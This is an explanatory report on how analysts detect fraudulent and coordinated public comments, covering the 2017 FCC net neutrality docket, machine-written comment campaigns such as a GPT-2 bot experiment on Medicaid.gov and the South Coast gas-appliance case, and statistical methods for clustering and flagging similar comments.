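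These bursts are good evidence of automated filing but poor evidence of fraud, because the FCC let organisations upload comments in bulk, and Hitlin and colleagues wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with doing so. Fight for the Future, a group campaigning against repeal, complained in its press release *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that the Pew study nonetheless mixed up genuine advocacy with fraud. The Pew Research Center replied that it had made no claims about which comments were legitimate. That is a fair account of what the study measured, but a reader who sees "94% duplicates" beside "false or misleading personal information" could easily take one as a measure of the other.

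### How exclusions reversed the majority

*FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket*, a report by the data analytics firm Emprata, covers 21.8 million comments, of which 60% opposed repealing net neutrality rules and 39% supported it. Of these comments, 7.75 million, nearly all against repeal, had email addresses from ten domains belonging to FakeMailGenerator.com, a site that creates temporary accounts. Without them, a majority supported repeal. Another 1.72 million comments gave foreign addresses, mostly in Russia, Germany and France, and 99.4% of these opposed repeal. With both groups excluded, support for repeal rose to 69.9%.

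| Comments counted | Against repeal | For repeal |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 60% | 39% |
| Without FakeMailGenerator addresses | 38% | 61% |
| Also without foreign addresses | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| Only texts that appear once | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The client for this study was Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups that wanted repeal. According to Benton Institute's *Survey*, the coalition presented the 69.9% figure to the FCC as the balance among comments that were neither fake nor unverifiable. Emprata was more cautious, warning that it could not authenticate anyone and that any conclusion would depend on which comments one considered real. It also published the figures behind the last row of the table, which do not support its client's position. Among comments that appeared only once, 1,516,296 opposed repeal and 23,309 supported it.

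Emprata and Pew disagreed on the most common comment. Emprata counted 7,569,190 copies of a one-sentence statement in favour of Title II, followed by "Sincerely" and a name. The sentence is not on Pew's list of the seven most common texts, whose top entry has 2.8 million copies. Emprata's list shows the signature as "NAME", which suggests that Emprata ignored who had signed. Based on word counts, two copies with different names would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.90, below Pew's threshold. Pew's researchers did group differently signed copies by hand, but only among the 100 most common comments. The different treatment of signatures could explain why Pew missed the largest group in the docket.

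### Asking the people named

Contacting the supposed commenters tests more directly whether comments were filed in other people's names. The *Wall Street Journal* and a research firm surveyed 2,757 people whose email addresses were among those on 818,000 identical comments supporting repeal, according to the article quoted in MacDailyNews' *Millions of people post ‘net neutrality’ comments on FCC docket* (2017). Of those surveyed, 72% said they had nothing to do with the comment.

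In a survey Kao led as a volunteer, the Startup Policy Lab quoted comments to a random sample of 450,000 commenters from both sides and asked whether they had submitted them. According to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017), 88% of respondents named on comments for repeal denied sending them, compared with 4% of those named on comments for net neutrality.

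Some people forget what they have signed, and others reply because they are angry. In a HackerNoon post of preliminary results, Kao acknowledged that response rates differed hugely between campaigns and that a full account of the method was still to come. Still, forgetting is unlikely to explain denial rates of 72% and 88%, since GAO's survey of commenters at other agencies found rates of at most 30%.

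The 4% figure has a different weakness. An email survey can find real people whose names someone else used, but an invented person with a disposable address never replies. The survey therefore could not measure how many of the nearly 8 million comments from FakeMailGenerator addresses were false. It showed only that most of the pro-neutrality commenters who replied were genuine.

### Upload records and stolen data

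Reporters at BuzzFeed News later traced some of the comments to the people who filed them. The FCC had accepted bulk uploads through Box.com, a file-sharing service, and its records included each uploader's email address. The journalist Jason Prechtel obtained these records under the Freedom of Information Act, and BuzzFeed News then obtained them too.

BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* checked large samples of commenters' email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a website that lists the data breaches an address has appeared in. In one group of 1.9 million comments, 94% of the addresses came from a single breach at a company called Modern Business Solutions. Media Bridge, a political consultancy working on a campaign for Broadband for America, had uploaded the whole group from one account. The group included the 1.3 million letters Kao had found.

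Media Bridge denied fraud, arguing that a high match rate was a sign of real people, since most Americans appear in some breached database. However, the reporters had matched the comments to a single breach, and no other major uploader's comments overlapped with it by more than 50%. In a spot check of 100 comments, they found names and street addresses copied exactly as they appeared in the stolen file, including one address with underscores in place of spaces. The listed commenters included two Democratic members of Congress, who disowned the comments, and a "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, whose details also matched the breach.

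Almost all the remaining 6% seemed to come from an earlier campaign. In 2016, about 100,000 comments opposed an FCC proposal on cable set-top boxes. A year later, 99.9% of the same names and addresses reappeared among Media Bridge's uploads on net neutrality. A real campaign would have had to contact the same 100,000 people again and persuade nearly all of them to comment on a different issue. One of the names belonged to Annie Reeves, who had died more than a year before the 2017 comment.

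BuzzFeed News also identified LCX Digital as the advertising firm that had supplied the names to Media Bridge, and looked at LCX's work elsewhere. LCX's data for more than 17,000 letters to Texas lawmakers showed people signing as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. Real signatures would mostly have come in waking hours, so the times were probably false.

### The attorney general's findings

The New York attorney general's office had been investigating since 2017 and issued subpoenas to more than a dozen organisations. It published its findings in May 2021. As Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press report, summarises them, nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. They came from three sources:

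| Source | Position | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| Unidentified, often with foreign addresses | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

The last two groups account for the 9.3 million comments under false identities that critics of mass commenting often cite. That figure excludes comments from the industry campaign, whose contractors took the names of real people.

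Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. The money paid for six "lead generators", companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers. The lead generators were supposed to attract supporters with rewards such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Instead, they filed comments under names they already had and invented the records of consent.

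BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes one chain of contractors in which the coalition hired a consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm that BuzzFeed News identifies as LCX. The firm claimed its advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people to comment, but investigators found that none of them had agreed. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names from stolen records and most of the rest from its own work on the earlier FCC proceeding. The findings confirmed what the reporters had inferred from the breach data two years earlier.

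The investigators found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the broadband industry's role. They found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and did not conclude that the companies had broken New York law. Because the industry's role was hidden, the campaign was astroturfing regardless of what the companies knew about the names. Three lead generators, together responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to change their practices and pay more than $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost.

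Text and address analysis had already revealed much of this. By the end of 2017, analysts had found the template behind the 1.3 million letters, and Emprata had isolated a group of 7.75 million comments that closely matches the 19-year-old's. But the docket could not show that this group came from one teenager rather than, say, a foreign government. Most of the industry's fake comments were form letters with real names, and only company records could show who paid for them and that the consent was false.

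The findings also discredit Emprata's 69.9% majority for repeal. Its count included 8.6 million comments for repeal, while investigators attributed 8.5 million comments to fraud by the campaign's contractors. The totals cover slightly different periods, so one cannot simply subtract them, but the apparent majority must have consisted almost entirely of fakes. Emprata had found valid street addresses on 84% of the pro-repeal comments it checked and 68% of the anti-repeal ones, but an address check cannot detect a contractor who copies a real address.

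### The 2014 docket

The FCC received nearly four million comments when it considered the original rules in 2014. The Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* compared 2.5 million of them with the 2017 comments, when some critics wanted the repeal thrown out because of the fake comments. It found that form letters made up 76% of comments in 2014 and 90% in 2017. In 2014, too, some people had reused an email address to submit different letters, and many mailing addresses were fictional.

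Form letters were simpler in the 2014 docket than in the 2017 one, when rotating phrases first appeared. In 2014, about 700,000 comments for the rules used identical text, while opponents used 25 letters, submitted in bundles of roughly 25,000. Sunlight Foundation's *One group dominates the second round of net neutrality comments* (2014) reports that these campaigns were easy to separate because their letters were uniform.

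The comparison shows that the FCC's system was already open to abuse when the result pleased supporters of net neutrality, but not that the abuse was as extensive. Form letters are not a fault in themselves, and the Technology Policy Institute gives no count of false identities for 2014. BuzzFeed News did find a comment against the rules in the name of Mark Dayton, then governor of Minnesota, whose spokesperson said he had not written it. One case cannot show how common the practice was, and nobody appears to have surveyed the 2014 commenters as the Startup Policy Lab did in 2017.

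### Opinion after removing duplicates

Because both sides' comments included so many form letters and fakes, several analysts examined the comments that people seemed to have written themselves. Kao read a random sample of 1,000 from the 800,000 comments outside any cluster and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. Singel, then a fellow at Stanford, matched 646,041 of these unique comments to congressional districts. Districts with Democratic representatives averaged 1,846 comments and those with Republican representatives 1,202, so interest was not confined to Democratic cities. Many commenters also understood the legal dispute over Title II. Singel was not neutral, having opposed the repeal as the founder of a startup (Education Week, 2018).

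Singel did not repeat the sampling in each district, arguing that it was "statistically impossible" for opinion to differ dramatically there. That claim is too strong, because a sample of 1,000 spread across 435 districts contains only two or three comments from each. The sample estimates opinion in the whole set with a margin of error well under one percentage point, but it gives almost no direct evidence about any one district.

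Other analysts defined "unique" differently. Pew's 6% is about 1.3 million comments, and Emprata found 1.5 million that appeared only once. The data analytics company Gravwell counted 3.9 million, and over 95% of the comments it judged "organic" favoured the rules, according to the Benton Institute's *More Than 80% Of All Net Neutrality Comments Were Sent By Bots*. Only the Technology Policy Institute reported that unique comments generally favoured repeal. It identified form letters in a sample of 220,000 comments by searching for 25 phrases, so it may have counted form letters without those phrases as unique.

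The agreement among the other studies is strong evidence that people who wrote their own comments overwhelmingly opposed repeal, but it doesn't show what Americans as a whole thought. Commenters chose to take part, many after a television host or an activist website asked them to. A poll would also reach people with mild opinions, who rarely write to a federal agency. Removing duplicates adds another bias, because it discards everyone who sincerely signed a form letter. If one side asks supporters to write in their own words and the other gives them a letter to sign, the first will look far more popular once duplicates are removed. Unique comments can also be fake, although the known operators in 2017 found it cheaper to use templates.

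### Whether fake comments matter

The research for ACUS found no evidence that false comments had caused widespread harm to rules. In *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs*, Herz (2021) asks what mass comments add if officials read them without counting them.

The FCC's record gives this view some support. American Commitment, a conservative group, claimed a "landslide" after helping to generate about 800,000 comments against the 2014 proposal, but the commissioners adopted the rules on a party-line vote. In 2017 most comments, taken at face value, opposed repeal, but the commissioners repealed the rules, again on a party-line vote.

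The organisers of the industry campaign nonetheless thought a large number of comments was worth paying for. According to their internal documents, they wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. A chairman who has already decided may still want to point to public support. The documents are evidence of what the organisers intended, but they do not show that the comments changed a vote or made the decision easier to defend.

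ProMarket (2021) published a reply arguing that the ACUS research had looked at the problem from the point of view of agency staff. According to the reply, a real person's comment has value even if it is a form letter, because taking part is a way for citizens to govern themselves, and false comments undermine that. During the proceeding, the digital rights group EFF had agreed that the FCC should not treat comments as ballots, but warned that an agency that responds to abuse by discounting public opinion is "answerable to no one".

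The reply is persuasive that false comments can do harm even when they don't influence a decision. Annie Reeves's daughter Sarah supported net neutrality, but found comments opposing it under both her own name and her mother's. The FCC gave her no way to remove either one. False letters can also make officials distrust real ones. South Carolina legislators received emails that constituents had not sent, in a campaign that also involved Media Bridge and LCX. Afterward, the House majority leader, Gary Simrill, said it was now unclear whether each new email was "fake advocacy or someone who really needs something".

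## Machine-written comments that avoid shared wording

In 2017 the broadband industry's contractors varied their letters with interchangeable phrases, and analysts found the template by comparing enough copies. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a thousand letters that make the same case in different words without a template. To find such a campaign, researchers have to compare what the letters mean, the order of their arguments, when they arrived, and where they came from.

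### Why phrase matching fails

Suppose one letter reads, "The fee punishes families who are already struggling with rent when their water heater breaks." Another reads, "Anyone whose old heater fails would owe extra, even if they can barely cover the rent." They make the same point but share no three-word shingle, so their Jaccard similarity is zero.

Whole letters usually share a few stock phrases, such as "I am writing to". But in a MinHash search with 20 bands of 5 numbers, a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.02 has only about a 1 in 16 million chance of reaching the closer comparison. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such pairs would also flag strangers who use the same stock phrases.

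A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible continuations and picking one, usually with some randomness. If a 150-word letter allowed just two suitable choices for each word, there would be 2^150 (about 1.4 × 10^45) possible letters. By contrast, every version of the sentence from the net neutrality template drew on the same 21 phrases.

### The Idaho experiment

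In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss describes a test from October 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Weiss further trained the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 model on earlier public comments, then built a bot that used it to write new comments and submitted them to Medicaid.gov.

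The bot filed 1,001 comments in four days, 55.3% of the 1,810 the site received. Many were relevant to the proposal, discussing its effects on coverage and costs or describing invented personal experiences. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. The site blocked one of the bot's internet addresses, but the others kept working, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019).

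Weiss also asked 108 people, recruited online and trained on easier examples, to sort a set of comments into human and machine-written. They classified the bot's comments correctly 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. The participants were paid survey-takers rather than agency staff, but the bot also used GPT-2, which is far weaker than today's models. The survey tested whether people could recognise a single machine-written comment. A computer may still be able to detect a thousand related comments in a docket, even if none of them looks suspicious on its own.

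Weiss recommended CAPTCHA tests like the one now on regulations.gov, which also limits automated filing, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* of a discussion on AI in rulemaking. These measures slow scripts, but they do not stop someone from pasting in machine-written text by hand or apply to comments sent by email.

### Grouping comments by meaning

Researchers can use embeddings to find reworded letters, as Jeff Kao did with the net neutrality comments. They first remove boilerplate, as they would for phrase matching, and split long submissions into passages, because a single embedding of a 15-page document would blur its separate arguments. An embedding model then turns each text into a vector, usually with hundreds or thousands of numbers.

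The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which the Pew team applied to word counts. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and the bottom adjusts for the vectors' lengths. For example, suppose three letters have vectors with unrealistically few numbers, A = (0.8, 0.6, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and C = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the similarity of A and B is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while that of A and C is 0.36. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.04 and 0.64.

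A density-based clustering program then searches for groups of letters that lie unusually close together. In DBSCAN, a common method, the researcher chooses a radius and a minimum number of letters, such as 0.10 and 20. A letter is a "core" letter if at least 20 letters, including itself, lie within 0.10 of it. Core letters within 0.10 of each other join the same cluster, along with any other letters within 0.10 of a core letter. The program leaves the rest ungrouped, which suits public comments because many people write letters that resemble no one else's.

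All the comments in a docket concern the same proposal, so they lie fairly close together. A wide radius may therefore put everyone who dislikes the rule in one cluster, while a narrow one may split a real campaign or miss it. A related method, HDBSCAN, tries a range of radii and keeps the groups that persist across much of that range. Researchers also need a baseline, such as letters from before the suspected campaign began, to see how similar comments from independent opponents of the rule tend to be.

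Embeddings make mistakes too. "The fee is fair" and "the fee is unfair" may have similar embeddings because they share a subject and nearly all their words. Spangher and colleagues used embeddings to match the claims in comments to passages in rules and agency responses. Embeddings alone had an F1 score of 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong matches and missed ones. Adding a second model that read both texts together raised the score to 0.69. Matching whole letters is a different task, but the result is a good reason to read the letters in a cluster before calling them a campaign.

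Researchers can also list each letter's arguments and compare their order. Five arguments can appear in 120 different orders, so two letters would rarely match by chance if every order were equally likely. But people often start with cost or follow the order of the agency's questions. A shared order is stronger evidence of coordination if it is unusual, for example if hundreds of letters go from rent to earthquake safety to the same minor exemption.

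### The South Coast gas-appliance rules

The best-known recent allegation of an AI comment campaign concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales of home furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric heat pumps. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set targets for heat pumps to make up 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, with fees of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 deaths. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, and on 6 June the board rejected the rules 7–5.

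The *Los Angeles Times* investigated the emails in February 2026, and Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints its article. Public records showed that the messages had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company and taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored trade-magazine article. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

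The reprint's headline goes further than the evidence, since the article says it is "not clear how AI was deployed". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Clevinger had earlier described contacting more than half a million people from the company's database of advocates. If each message came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, was "highly skeptical" of the denial. No published analysis of the messages settles the dispute.

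In an emailed statement, Klink defended the campaign as a way to inform residents about the rules' high cost and make it easy for them to contact the board. Klink said the campaign was part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

The district's staff also concluded that the messages were suspect after reviewing language patterns and metadata (technical details such as sending addresses), according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Several messages in different people's names came from a single CiviClick email address, although an advocacy platform could also send genuine messages that way.

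They then contacted 172 of the people named. Five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The three denials are serious evidence that someone filed comments in other people's names, but five replies are too few to show how common this was. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of false messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Angry people may also have been more likely to reply, as in the net neutrality surveys. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

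Outside researchers would struggle to do better from the public record. South Coast AQMD's web page of letters on the two rules lists batches containing only about 850 opposition letters, along with letters posted individually. Clustering all 20,000 emails would require a records request.

Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But local governments had also pressured the board, and a federal prosecutor had warned it that restrictions on gas appliances would end up in court. About 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against the restrictions.

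Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials made a similar request, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Neither prosecutor had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the case that month.

### Similar allegations and a new law

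CiviClick also handled emails supporting a gas pipeline in North Carolina. Takemura reports that two county commissioners there replied to messages they thought came from constituents, then learned that the people named had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending emails against air-quality rules through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, traced money from the oil company to the accused group, which claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the rules. The denials suggest that someone misused names, but do not establish that software wrote the messages.

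California has since passed a law on AI and public participation, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

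The ban applies only when someone uses both AI and a false name. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the South Coast messages even if every name on them had been false. It also would not have covered the contractors who filed template letters under stolen names in 2017. Other laws against fraud or impersonation could apply in either case.

### Timing and sending records

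Rewriting a letter does not change where it came from or when it arrived. An agency's server may record each sender's internet address, and hundreds of differently worded letters from one address are suspicious even if their text is not. These records are rarely public, so outside researchers usually need the agency's help to see them.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, used such records to examine comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise* that the state received 17,419 comments. At least 10,000 contained the same letter in favour of the project and came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent only one comment. About 4,700 others, mostly against the permit, came from 17 addresses, an average of 276 each. Text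 matching would easily find the supporters' campaign but could miss much of the opponents' activity if their wording varied.

Neither pattern shows whether the names are genuine, because a group can send real supporters' letters from one server, and a letter sent from its own address can still use someone's name without permission. In June, residents had complained that, after canvassers for the project approached them, their names appeared on supportive comments without their permission. Torrez also found that 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations all came from one computer. Several of the officials said they had not written or authorised them.

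Attorney General Torrez said the findings did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment or what anyone intended. He asked the state to preserve its records, mark the flagged comments as unverified, and consider reopening the comment period if it could not verify them.

### A thousand people and one chatbot

Suppose a thousand people read about a proposed licensing rule for AI systems, and each asks the same chatbot to help write an objection. Nobody organised them, and their objections are sincere. Their letters may still form a tight cluster, with the same arguments in much the same order, and many may arrive on the day of a prominent news story.

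It makes more sense to treat a general-purpose chatbot like the agency's notice, which influences many comments without organising anyone. Read literally, the definition would count comments written with the same chatbot as coordinated, because they draw their wording and arguments from a common source, but that would stretch the term to cover anyone who uses popular software. A chatbot counts as a common source if someone sets it up to promote a position, for example on a campaign website with hidden instructions about which arguments to use. The letters might look the same in both cases.

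DOCKETBench, a test that Spangher and colleagues built from their comment dataset, gives some idea of what chatbots tend to write. They asked five language models how 558 sets of proposed federal rules should change, then compared the answers with the public's comments. Depending on the model and the prompt, only 18–30% of the models' claims matched one that a human commenter had made. A much larger share of their writing styles and ways of arguing, 65–82%, matched a human example.

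The models also strongly favored certain kinds of claims. About 60% of the claims by GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, were procedural, compared with 16% of human claims. It recommended modifying a proposal in 86% of its claims, compared with 44% for people, and drew on personal experience in fewer than 1%. People collectively commented on 46% of the provisions, while the models covered 78–99%. Telling a model to write as a union or another interest group changed its stance more than its arguments, and raised the share of its claims that matched human ones by at most 2.2 percentage points.

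These habits would make letters from unconnected users more alike. But the benchmark compared models with people and did not measure how similar a thousand users' letters would be. It also used prompts requesting open-ended feedback on a rule, whereas real users often supply their own opinions and experiences. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

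| Evidence | Campaign with a fresh letter for each name | A thousand people using one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Shared phrases | Few | Few |
| Meaning and order of arguments | Very similar | Often very similar |
| Timing | Often follows the organiser's mailings or uploads | Often follows news coverage or a deadline |
| Sending records | Often one platform or a few servers | Mostly separate homes, offices and phones |
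| Answers from the people named | Some may mention an organiser or deny sending the letter | Most say they sent it themselves |

An official who dismissed the cluster as a campaign would be ignoring a thousand real people. Treating each letter as independent evidence of why people object would also be a mistake, because a person may sincerely oppose the rule but accept whatever reasons the chatbot suggests. A thousand letters about procedure therefore do not show that all the senders were worried about it.

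### Detectors of machine-written text

Software that detects machine-written text estimates whether a model produced a passage, but it can't determine whether an organiser was involved. A perfect detector would flag the comments of a thousand people who used chatbots, but not a human-written letter that a union's members signed. It would also miss a form letter that a contractor wrote without a model and filed under stolen names.

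Detectors can still help estimate how much comment text comes from AI. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that Claude wrote from the researchers' prompts, describes running a detector called Pangram on 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings. Pangram classified 131 (91%) as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the figures are weak evidence about mass campaigns, where machine-written letters would be more useful.

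One of the remaining 11 comments, from the satellite company Embratel, shows why a yes-or-no label can mislead. Pangram, which scores overlapping passages separately, found almost no sign of AI in the opening sections on the company and its main legal arguments, but gave later, more routine sections scores of up to 79%. The company's lawyers may have written the core of the filing themselves and used AI for the rest, which is a normal use of a writing tool.

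Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes in a large docket. Pew Research Center used an open version of the detector Pangram and found significant signs of AI in 1.09% of .com pages from the first half of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Some of those pages may have contained earlier kinds of machine-written text, but many were probably false positives.

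Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human comments and catches 90% of machine-written ones. If 2,000 of the 100,000 comments in a docket were machine-written, it would flag 1,800 machine-written comments and 980 human ones. People would have written more than a third of the flagged comments. The error rate for public comments may differ from the rate for web pages, and short comments give a detector less text to analyze.

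Correctly flagging a comment as machine-written can also do harm. Someone with a disability or limited English may rely on a chatbot to express their own view. A correspondence official in Britain's Labour Party estimated that half the emails the party receives involve AI in some way, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a British report. If commenters used chatbots that often, a filter could exclude half of them without catching anyone using a false name. An agency that discards flagged comments may also discard an argument that it has a legal duty to answer.

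Checking identities addresses the problem of false names more directly, but it can put sincere people off too. Planning Magazine quotes Kelly Hickler, a community engagement specialist, who warns that people may stay away if they fear their personal data will leak. Hickler suggests asking for something small, such as a ZIP code. That would deter fewer people, but a contractor with a stolen mailing list could still supply it.

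## Shared talking points among organisations

Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups often write their own comments, so a search for form letters will miss many of the links between them. A shared talking point is a claim or request that recurs in separately written comments. For example, two groups might both claim that training AI models on copyrighted works is legal, or both ask the government not to change copyright law.

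Two organisations may make the same point for several reasons. One lawyer or trade association may have drafted text for both. A common funder may have given them arguments as well as money. One may have imitated a public text, such as a court brief or a campaign's published principles. They may also agree independently because they have the same interests and are answering the same questions.

Two organisations' comments are coordinated if they had the same drafter, or if both organisations copied the same public text, even if they have never been in contact. Comments that agree independently are not coordinated. A shared funder is only a reason to look more closely, because a company can fund two groups without telling either what to write.

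### Extracting and matching claims

Researchers can use a language model to list each comment's claims about how things are and its requests about what the government should do. The model also copies the passage that supports each item. A program can then discard any item whose passage does not appear in the comment, and a person can check a sample of the rest.

A list of shared talking points has to record who makes each claim. In its comment on the AI Action Plan, the Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents creators and copyright owners, quotes OpenAI, Google and a technology trade association as saying that copyright law needs no major change. It quotes them because they are opponents who agree with it on this point. A program that compared only wording might flag the quotations as coordination between the Alliance and OpenAI.

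Researchers can next match items by meaning, using embeddings to find likely matches and a second model to check each pair, as in Spangher and colleagues' tests. They should expect a fair number of mistakes.

Researchers also have to decide how specific a point must be. "Protect copyright" would match hundreds of comments, while an unusual argument against one licensing system might match two. A common solution is to give rare points more weight. If n of N comments make a point, its weight can be

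w = ln(N / n)

In a docket with 721 comments from organisations, a point that 360 of them make has a weight of about 0.7, and a point that only two make has a weight of about 5.9. The similarity of two comments is the total weight of the points they share, divided by the total weight of the distinct points that appear in either comment. This is a weighted Jaccard similarity.

### Choosing a baseline

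A raw similarity score means little without a baseline. A good baseline uses organisations of the same type and on the same side, with comments of similar length. Suppose two photographers' associations have a similarity of 0.40, the average pair of comments in the docket scores 0.10, and the average pair of rights holders' associations answering the same questions scores 0.35. The two associations look suspiciously alike compared with the whole docket, but their excess similarity is only 0.05 when compared with rights holders' associations.

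Researchers can then test whether known ties predict excess similarity. Tax returns list grants, lobbying registrations list clients, and organisations often publish the names of their members and lawyers. It is best to collect these records for every organisation before looking at the similarity scores. Most large organisations in Washington have some connection to one another, so a researcher who searches only for ties between suspicious pairs will probably find them.

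Texts with a known drafter can show whether the measure works. In April 2026, the technology trade groups CCIA and NetChoice and AI Progress, a coalition of AI companies, supported Anthropic against music publishers in *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026). In August, the same three groups filed a brief with the same two lawyers in another case about AI training, *In re Mosaic LLM*. The August brief repeats much of the earlier argument that copyright does not protect authors from competition by new works, but it drops a hypothetical example about a children's book and adds a reply to the other side's reading of earlier cases. A useful measure should give these briefs a high score despite the edits.

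The Association of American Publishers (2026) and other publishers' groups filed a joint brief in *Mosaic* on the same day. Comparing it with the technology groups' brief would test the measure for false positives, since the two briefs take opposing sides in the same dispute. If this pair also scored high, the measure would be detecting the subject of the case rather than a common drafter.

### Why most flagged pairs can be false

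Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms, because a docket contains so many pairs. Suppose 721 organisations comment, slightly fewer than the 755 in the AI Action Plan docket. They make

721 × 720 / 2 = 259,560 pairs

Suppose 200 of these pairs are coordinated. A test with 90% recall would find 180 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 259,360 pairs, it adds about 2,594 false alarms. Only 180 of the 2,774 flagged pairs, or about 6.5%, would actually be coordinated.

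| False-positive rate | Real pairs flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged pairs that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 2,594 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 259 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 180 | 26 | 87% |

The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.07% for half the flagged pairs to be true positives. To measure a rate that low, researchers would need a very large set of pairs known to be independent, and the docket does not show which pairs are.

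Known ties can narrow the search. Suppose documents show ties between 1,000 of the pairs, including 100 of the 200 coordinated pairs. Applied to those 1,000, the same test would flag 90 coordinated pairs and only 9 others, so 91% of the flags would be correct. But a search limited to pairs with known ties would miss the other 100 coordinated pairs, including any whose organisers had kept their connection out of public records.

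Counting pairs can exaggerate coordination, as it can with form letters. A single coalition of 20 organisations would account for 190 of the 200 pairs in this example. False alarms also cluster, because a long comment that covers every standard argument will resemble many others.

### Corporate donations and nonprofits' comments

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a company's grant to a nonprofit predicts similarity between their comments. It used comments that organisations posted on regulations.gov between 2003 and 2016, and tax records of grants from large American companies' charitable foundations. The sample included 892 companies with 16,008 comments, and 11,002 nonprofits that had received a foundation grant and commented at least once.

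One example from Bertrand and colleagues is Bank of America, which in 2010 gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes affordable housing and credit. The next year, both opposed parts of a proposed mortgage rule, arguing that it would stop some people from getting loans. The researchers do not accuse either of deception. A bank and a housing group could sincerely agree on this, but an official who didn't know about the grant might give their agreement more weight than one who did.

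In one study, companies and nonprofits were more likely to comment on the same rule after a donation between them. In an average year, only 0.175% of possible pairs commented on the same rule. A donation in the same or the previous year was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76% of the average. This estimate compares each pair with itself at other times, so a long-standing shared interest cannot explain the increase. With further controls for how active each organisation was in each year, the increase was 46%.

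They then compared the texts of comments on the same rule. They used latent semantic analysis, an older relative of embeddings that represents documents by patterns of words that tend to occur together, and measured the cosine similarity. In simplified notation, one of their models is

S = β₀ + β₁D + pair average + rule average + error

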